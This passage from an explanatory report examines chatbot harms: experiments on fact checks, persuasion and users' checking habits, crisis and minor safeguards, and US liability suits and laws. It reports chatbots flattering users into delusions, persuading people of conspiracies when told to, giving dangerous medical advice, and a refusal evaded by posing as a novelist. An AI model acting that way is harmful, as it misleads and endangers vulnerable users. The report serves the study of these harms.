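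The researchers also ran an experiment with about 1,600 Americans. Reading the bots' fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks had in other studies. The benefit was more uneven when people knew that a verdict came from Grok, because Democrats and Republicans then responded to it differently. They did not differ in this way when the verdict came from Perplexity. So a correct verdict may fail to persuade people who distrust the company behind the chatbot.

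The two experiments used different material and measured belief differently, so their results do not allow a direct comparison of old and new models. Together they suggest that AI fact checks can help readers when the verdicts are clear and mostly right, but they provide little evidence about how often readers notice a wrong verdict.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, or into them

Chatbots can also correct beliefs that people have held for years. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons in three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic.

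Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who had been 80% sure would end up about 64% sure. The effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true. Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but earlier attempts to change such beliefs had often achieved very little.

Later work suggests that the effect came from the evidence itself. Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions in *Just the facts* (2025), and the effect disappeared when the model could not use facts and evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so people were not just deferring to a machine they considered objective.

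A chatbot can also supply convincing evidence for a false claim. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. A version without safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version was nearly as effective. Participants rated the model more favourably when it promoted the conspiracy. A second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy.

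In experiments with almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in chatbots' political arguments. Chatbots persuaded best when they packed their messages with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which side the chatbot would take. At home, believers choose the question and can stop if they dislike the answer. Someone who asks a leading question, such as why the government is hiding the truth, may get either the patient rebuttal that Costello and colleagues tested or the agreement that fed the delusional spirals in section 6.

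## What makes users check answers, and what protects users in crisis?

Most people say they check what chatbots tell them. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and only 39 said they never verified an answer. Observed behaviour is less reassuring, since nearly a third of participants in the quiz experiment in section 3 opened no ordinary web pages.

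The decision to check an answer resembles Network Rail's decision to stop the trains in section 8. If *q* is the probability that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of a check that would reveal the mistake, a user should check whenever

*qL* > *C*

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of grant deadlines wrong, and missing one costs an applicant £1,000. Checking a deadline is then worth up to £50 to her, and opening the agency's page takes a minute. A link to that page lowers *C* by making the check easier. Marking doubtful statements shows her where *q*, the chance of error, is high. A permanent notice that chatbots make mistakes raises her estimate of *q* equally for every answer, so it doesn't help her choose which ones to check.

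Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people tend to accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more than they can process. A safeguard that gives them more to read could therefore make them check less.

### Links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from a fictitious chatbot. Some answers came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, and some with both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, a combination few other measures have achieved.

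Yet participants opened the sources only 22% to 28% of the time, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The paper suggests that the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sources, which the researchers had vetted, than from reading them. Ordinary chatbots do not vet sources this way, and the pages they cite do not always support their claims (section 9). Kim and colleagues also found that people were less likely to ask follow-up questions when an answer came with sources, so a bad link might discourage the question that would have exposed it.

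In the saved conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users expressed more doubt about answers that contained links. Compared with simply carrying on, users were about 1.7 times as likely to ask for evidence after an answer with a web address, and about 1.9 times as likely to dispute it. This is only a correlation, and chatbots may give links more often on subjects that people already argue about.

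### Doubt about the whole answer

A chatbot can also say how sure it is, and the wording seems to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

In a much larger test of labels, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one conversation about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. Most screenshots carried an indicator, such as a "high confidence" label, a percentage or source icons. The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

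On a five-point scale, people rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 when they saw a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. Correct answers were also rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did, and both effects were small. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust.

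A real product's labels would follow its accuracy at least loosely, which could make them more useful than the ones in this experiment. But the participants only rated a screenshot, with no decision to make and nothing to check, so the experiment cannot show whether such labels prompt anyone to verify an answer. The labels might even discourage checking. One of eight chatbot users the researchers interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

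### Marks on doubtful words and steps

Villavicencio and colleagues tested finer ways to mark uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer that was right half the time. One group saw plain answers. The others also saw a single uncertainty score, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

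| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Scores for each step led people to check less. They opened links for 32% of answers instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Perhaps they felt the display had already shown them the weak points.

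Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (89% instead of 83%) and when it was wrong (57% instead of 52%). Because the AI was wrong half the time, this didn't improve their accuracy. If it had been right on 90% of the questions, the same shifts would have raised their accuracy by about five percentage points, but by making them trust it more, not by helping them find mistakes. The three displays differed in design and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in results.

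Shading based on word probabilities shows how predictable a word was to the model, not whether the statement is true. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents another method for finding doubtful passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers do worst when a model makes the same false claim every time, because the claim then looks certain.

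### Warnings, hints and deciding first

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three measures on 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. One group saw the advice with a warning to verify it, another saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. A control group saw ordinary advice.

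The measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. As section 2 showed, a general drop in reliance lowers a user's score when the chatbot is usually right. Only the warning made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and only on the logic questions. Leaving the answer unstated helped people stick with their own judgment when that was better, but they took significantly more time. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice.

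*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A user who knows that a chatbot often gets dates wrong can check the dates in its answer.

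Critics of warnings also say that people soon stop noticing them. This is plausible, but most of the experiments described here lasted a single session and could not test it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes disclaimers as ineffective even among its technically literate respondents, but it had only 52 of them, relied on their own ratings, and did not test the effect of repeated exposure. Supporters can reply that companies should make warnings rarer and more specific. A warning on one answer in 20 can point users to a doubtful answer, which a permanent notice cannot do. However, this works only if the software can identify which answers are doubtful, and it often fails to detect confident errors.

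Cognitive forcing has a better record. It makes people think before they see the AI's answer, or argue against it before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people overrelied on AI significantly less often when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong than when they got ordinary explanations. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

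Bo and colleagues made every participant decide first, as did the experiment on student dropouts in section 3, so neither study could measure how much that step helps on its own. Deciding first also suits some questions better than others. A student can attempt a logic problem before looking at the solution, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar drug may have no opinion to start from.

### Clarifying questions

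A chatbot that asks what the user needs before answering seems more careful, and often is. Such a question might have kept the man with bromism out of hospital.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how such questions affect users. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that an installer or the buyer could fit within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Every participant then saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. One recommended lock, for example, would take two weeks to arrive.

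| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more satisfied with the assistant and quicker to accept what it proposed, right or wrong. People were more likely to miss a mistake in the part of the plan that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of those answers, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Someone who has just said she wants to install the lock herself may see that the answer respects her wish and overlook a problem with the delivery date.

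Clarifying questions could still improve safety if they prevent more errors than users miss by being less careful. This experiment could not measure that, because the researchers fixed the number of wrong answers in advance. In ordinary use, the questions should prevent some mistakes.

### Considerations instead of a verdict

Personal questions often have no answer that users can look up, so Cheng and colleagues tried to change how chatbots answer them. A chatbot asked "Should I do a PhD?" can advise the user to do one, or describe what doctoral study involves and help the user think it over. Models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. When left to guess what the user wanted, the large commercial models assumed it was a fast answer in 47% to 58% of cases.

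Cheng and colleagues also retrained four small open models to give fewer verdicts, then asked 198 people to compare the new replies with the originals. People chose the new reply 46% of the time. When asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the new one 53% of the time, which could be due to chance. Automatic quality scores fell most for the models that gave the fewest verdicts, so a company that trains its models for high scores may well make them give more verdicts again. The researchers did not test whether people make better decisions with the new replies or later ask for fewer verdicts.

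A chatbot should also answer some questions directly. When Mathias Habib asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, a balanced list of considerations would have been a dangerous reply.

### Finding people in crisis and bringing in help

Safeguards for people in crisis usually start with software that looks for signs of suicidal intent in a user's messages. When it finds them, the chatbot should respond with care, withhold information about methods and suggest a helpline. After the Belgian man's death in 2023, Chai began adding this kind of message below conversations on dangerous subjects. A journalist who then tested the app still got answers she considered very harmful when she asked for them directly.

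Disguised requests, such as Adam Raine's and Luca Walker's, are harder to catch. In Wales, an 18-year-old who murdered his mother in October 2025 had got past a refusal from DeepSeek's chatbot by saying he was writing a book. Software that judges each message alone will miss some of these cases, but treating every dark story as a warning sign will interrupt many novelists.

Little is known about what happens after a chatbot refers someone to a helpline. No company appears to have published how many users then contact one. Referrals also rely on users to seek help themselves when they may be least able to do so.

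Handing the conversation to a human would avoid that problem but require many more staff. If a trained person spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week who may show signs of suicidal planning, the work would take 300,000 hours a week, or about 7,500 full-time jobs. The reviewers would also need to know when to contact someone else. OpenAI faced this decision over a different danger before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which led to eight deaths. Months earlier, its software had found the attacker's account, and the company had banned it over scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the activity did not meet their threshold. OpenAI later changed its guidelines on when to notify police in cases involving violence.

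The evidence is strongest for changes to training. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o in the replay tests in section 6, and newer models in general handled an obvious crisis better in Transluce's simulations in section 7. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their own results, but these are harder to compare.

### Safeguards for minors

Character.AI has taken the strongest measures. In October 2024, the month Sewell Setzer's mother sued, it announced better detection of harmful messages, a more restricted model for minors, and reminders that its characters are not real people. A year later it decided to ban under-18s from open-ended chat. The ban took effect on November 25, 2025, after a transition that limited minors to two hours of chat a day and then less. The company planned to verify ages and steer teenagers towards making videos and stories. The ban may mean that the earlier measures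 had not worked well enough, but the company was also under pressure from lawsuits and regulators' questions.

Meta said in August 2025 that it would retrain its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or inappropriate romantic topics with teenagers. It also limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity, and called these changes temporary.

OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. Parents can link their account to their child's and change the child's settings, and OpenAI said it would alert them if the child seemed to be in acute distress. These controls protect only teenagers whose parents know about the account and link to it, so in January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out software that estimates from a user's behaviour and account details whether they are a minor, and automatically applies the teenage settings if so. Habib, who was 15,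 died three months later. It doesn't appear to be publicly known whether either measure was active on his account.

### What nobody has measured

None of these measures appears to have been tested for its effect on deaths, injuries or financial losses. Experiments measured how links, marks, warnings and clarifying questions affect people's choices, mostly with invented stakes. For replies without verdicts, researchers measured only people's preferences. Tests of crisis training score what a chatbot writes to a simulated user or in a replayed conversation. No company seems to have published results for parental controls, age prediction or Character.AI's ban. Parts of the United States now require some of these safeguards by law.

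Researchers with access to health records could study the effect of Character.AI's ban by comparing how often users aged 17 and users aged 18 needed emergency care for self-harm before and after it took effect in November 2025. The ban applied only to the younger group, and the two groups are otherwise much alike.

### Silence, surveillance and mistaken ages

A chatbot that refuses to talk about suicide may leave a user like Sophie Rottenberg more alone, as section 5 noted. The usual reply is that a chatbot can withhold information about methods while still listening and helping the user contact someone. This answers the objection to refusals but not the one to Character.AI's ban, which took companions away from teenagers who may have depended on them. The company reduced hours gradually, presumably to soften the break, but it is unknown whether this worked.

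Detection also requires software to read people's most private messages, and an alert shows them to somebody else. In the example in section 7, two-thirds of the flagged users were not in danger. If the same were true of 1.8 million flagged users a week, human reviewers would read the conversations of 1.2 million people who were not in danger. Some users would stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew this, and a teenager with a violent parent could be in more danger after an alert. Defenders of monitoring can point to Walker's and Rottenberg's parents, who learned how much their children were suffering only after the children had died. Companies could reduce the intrusion by telling users in advance what triggers a review, involving people only when the signs are strong, and letting users choose whom to alert. With each of these limits, companies would also miss some emergencies.

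Age checks can mistake adults for children and children for adults. If a tenth of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were minors and the software classified 95% of each group correctly, it would treat 54 million adults as children and 6 million children as adults. Supporters reply that the first mistake is easy to fix, because adults can prove their age, and that protecting the other 114 million minors is worth the inconvenience. But adults would have to hand over more personal data to prove their age, and the 6 million children would have no reason to report the error. Age checks also do nothing to protect adults, who made up most of the people in the known suicide cases.

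## Who is legally responsible when a user acts on a chatbot's answer?

American law has no special rule for who pays when someone acts on a chatbot's answer and is harmed. Families rely on rules that courts developed for defective machines, dangerous drugs and careless professionals. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a user's death.

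### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a civil case, plaintiffs must show that each part of a claim is more likely true than not. Most of the families suing OpenAI make several of the claims below, described roughly as California law defines them. The allegations come from the plaintiffs' petition to join their cases, published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Allegation against OpenAI |
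|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the person a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused harm | It released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing |
| Defective design | The design was less safe than users would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits, and it caused harm | Memory, flattery and a human-like manner made users dependent |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a risk that users would not recognise, and a proper warning would have prevented the harm | It did not warn users about these risks |
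| Wrongful death | A wrongful act, such as one of those above, caused the death of a close relative | ChatGPT contributed to the deaths |

Negligence depends on what care was reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test that resembles Network Rail's decision in section 8. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

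*B* < *PL*

Suppose a safeguard would cost $20 million a year and prevent five deaths. If a jury valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss without it would be $50 million, so leaving it out would be careless. Juries rarely calculate like this, and nobody has measured how many deaths any chatbot safeguard prevents.

A claim of defective design can succeed even if the company was careful. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Adam Raine's parents say a safer design already existed. According to Bloomberg Law, they allege that OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

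A chatbot's harmful answer is hard to trace to a faulty part. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative model produces certain words. But plaintiffs may not need to explain the words if they can show that the product lacked a cut-off that a safe design would have included.

Some families also argue that OpenAI broke laws meant to protect people, which can count as negligence in itself. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and Zane Shamblin's parents accuse OpenAI of doing so, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). This is difficult to prove against a company that trained its chatbot to recommend helplines, because the act must be deliberate. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Bowen Wan's parents allege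 ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence. Sam Nelson's parents make a similar claim.

### Is a chatbot a product?

The rules on defective design apply to products, and companies say chatbots are services. The most important ruling on this question so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida let most of his mother's claims proceed, including wrongful death. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

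Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does.

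His objection is strongest when the harm comes from a wrong answer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a reference book about mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass.

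ChatGPT's schedule for stopping Wan's epilepsy drug could fall on either side of this line. It was information, like the text of the book, but ChatGPT tailored it to one patient, who used it to decide what to take each day. If courts follow the book case, it may be easier to sue over a missing age check than over dangerous medical advice.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, National Law Review reports. Courts may not need to decide whether a chatbot as a whole is a product or a service. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes judges asking whether particular features work like the warnings, default settings and safeguards of ordinary products. Even a company that eventually wins may have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments long before trial.

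Conway also let claims proceed against Google on the theory that Google's technology was a component of Character.AI. Goldman warns that, on this reasoning, any developer that lets other companies build on its model might be liable for what they build. But if those developers were not liable, a small company could put a powerful model in a dangerous app and be unable to pay the people it harmed.

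### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court-awarded damages. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", MTSU reports.

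*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account of the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar suits against other media for decades. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to his music. Goldman thinks that strings of words are obviously speech and that the real question is who is speaking.

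Unlike a song, a chatbot's answer is addressed to one person, who may have just told the chatbot that they want to die. American courts do not protect everything people say to someone who is suicidal. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a young woman's free-speech defence and upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter after she had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. A court could therefore accept that a chatbot's output is speech and still hold the company liable for some of it.

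Higher courts have not decided whether the free-speech defence is valid. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and the settlement ended the case before a later appeal was possible. OpenAI has since raised the defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, has asked the court to reject it.

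### Other people's content, and the social media verdict

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from many lawsuits over content that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue the author but not Facebook. A chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to this protection because its own software writes the replies. The defence might work better when a chatbot only quotes a web page.

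The social media cases in California show how plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over design. In 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims proceed. In November 2025, a California judge again rejected the companies' Section 230 defence and sent three cases to juries (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm that the design of Instagram and YouTube caused a young user.

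This suggests that OpenAI could persuade a court that ChatGPT is a service and still lose on negligence. But one jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and the two kinds of case differ. Social media plaintiffs complain about features such as endless scrolling, while the families suing OpenAI complain largely about what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI would find it harder to blame third parties for those words, but easier to defend them as speech.

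### Misuse and the user's own decision

OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company says he broke its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

In California, misuse completely defeats a product liability claim only if it was so unusual that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a teenager telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, since it had trained the software to respond to them. A jury could still reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. If the jury put a family's loss at $5 million and the user's share at 40%, the company would pay $3 million.

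Another defence is that suicide is the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. Many American courts used to accept this almost automatically, with exceptions for hospitals and others with a person in their care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to send him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot used as a confidant has no greater duty than a pastor. The families can reply that nobody accused those pastors of encouraging suicide. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted for the time being that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

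Even if the company owed a duty of care, the plaintiff must prove causation. Under California law, the company's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only cause, so Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat his parents' claim. However, conduct normally does not count if the same harm would have happened without it, which is the strongest of the three claims in section 7.

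Statistics alone would probably not prove this. For a given death to be more likely than not one of the excess deaths described in section 7, their share of all the users' deaths must be above one half:

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R* > ½, so *R* > 2

To show from statistics alone that a chatbot probably caused a relative's death, a family would need evidence that chatbot use more than doubles the risk of death. Some American courts have used this threshold in suits over drugs and chemicals. A smaller increase would not be enough, so families will depend on transcripts and on witnesses who knew the person.

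When a user harms someone else, the company can also argue that it did not know what the user planned. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the Florida gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is harder to make about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had found and banned the attacker's account months earlier. In April 2026, victims and their families filed seven suits over that attack, Michigan Public reports.

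### The cases in December 2026

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Because a settlement avoids a trial, the legal questions remain open for later cases.

| Case | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| *Garcia* and related suits against Character Technologies and Google | Settled in January 2026 |
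| *Raine* and 32 other suits against OpenAI in San Francisco | Preparing for trial, with no trial date apparently public |
| Federal suit for Soelberg's estate against OpenAI | Judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it |
| Gavalas's father against Google | No ruling on liability apparently public |
| Nine US states against OpenAI | Filed in June and October 2026 |

The Raines opposed joining their case to the others, while OpenAI supported it. In February, Judge Stephen Murphy sided with OpenAI and paused all the cases until a new judge took over, which also halted arguments over whether the claims were legally sound. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee in August. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing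 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court, Fortune (2025) reports, and his estate sued OpenAI in federal court. Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue because the state case would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

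### "Expert-level", but do not rely on it

OpenAI tells people in its terms of use not to rely on ChatGPT's output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". When it announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it promised to put "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" and also said that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional".

A company can honestly advertise its chatbot as an expert and warn in its terms of use that the chatbot makes mistakes, because experts also make mistakes. But the advertisement encourages people to treat the chatbot as an authority, and the terms hold them responsible if they do. Few users read the terms, and in California a minor can cancel most contracts. Companies also generally cannot use a contract to escape liability when a defective product injures a consumer.

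Warnings about possible errors have helped OpenAI in at least one case. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong. The journalist had soon discovered the error and never published it. Such warnings might protect a company less if the plaintiff had believed the answer and been harmed as a result.

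The tribunal in the Air Canada case took a stricter view of a company's responsibility for its own chatbot. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts do not have to follow it. Its reasoning also fits a company describing its own refund policy better than it fits OpenAI answering questions on any subject.

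Marketing can itself be the basis of a claim. In *Garcia*, Conway let a deceptive practices claim proceed that cited characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Goldman objects that such labels look more like part of a game than an offer of licensed treatment. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe, and also accused it of falsely presenting the product as "trustworthy and reliable". Florida had brought a similar suit in June. States suing over deceptive marketing generally do not have to prove that it caused a particular death, so they may avoid the hardest part of the families' cases.

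### What the new laws require

California and New York were the first American states to pass laws on companion chatbots. Their laws define the term broadly enough that it arguably covers ChatGPT.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Saying that it is AI | If a reasonable person could be misled | At the start, and every three hours |
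| Suicidal users | A published protocol that includes crisis referrals | A protocol that includes crisis referrals |
| Extra rules for known minors | Reminders every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content | None |
| Who can sue | Anyone the violation injures, for at least $1,000 per violation | The state attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |

Most of what these laws require would not have changed the best-known cases. ChatGPT repeatedly advised Raine to seek help, and most of the people who died knew they were talking to a program. SB 243 may matter more for lawsuits, because a family can sue over a missing protocol without first proving that a chatbot is a product. Another California law, AB 316, prevents a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously, though the company can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm.

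US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify the ages of chatbot users. It does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026.

Some countries go further than California and New York. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would require a human to take over when a user talks about suicide. Since March 2026, Australia has required companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm.

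The European Union's revised directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. However, according to the directive's introduction, information is not a product. European judges may therefore face the same question as the American court in the mushroom case when a chatbot's wrong answer harms someone.
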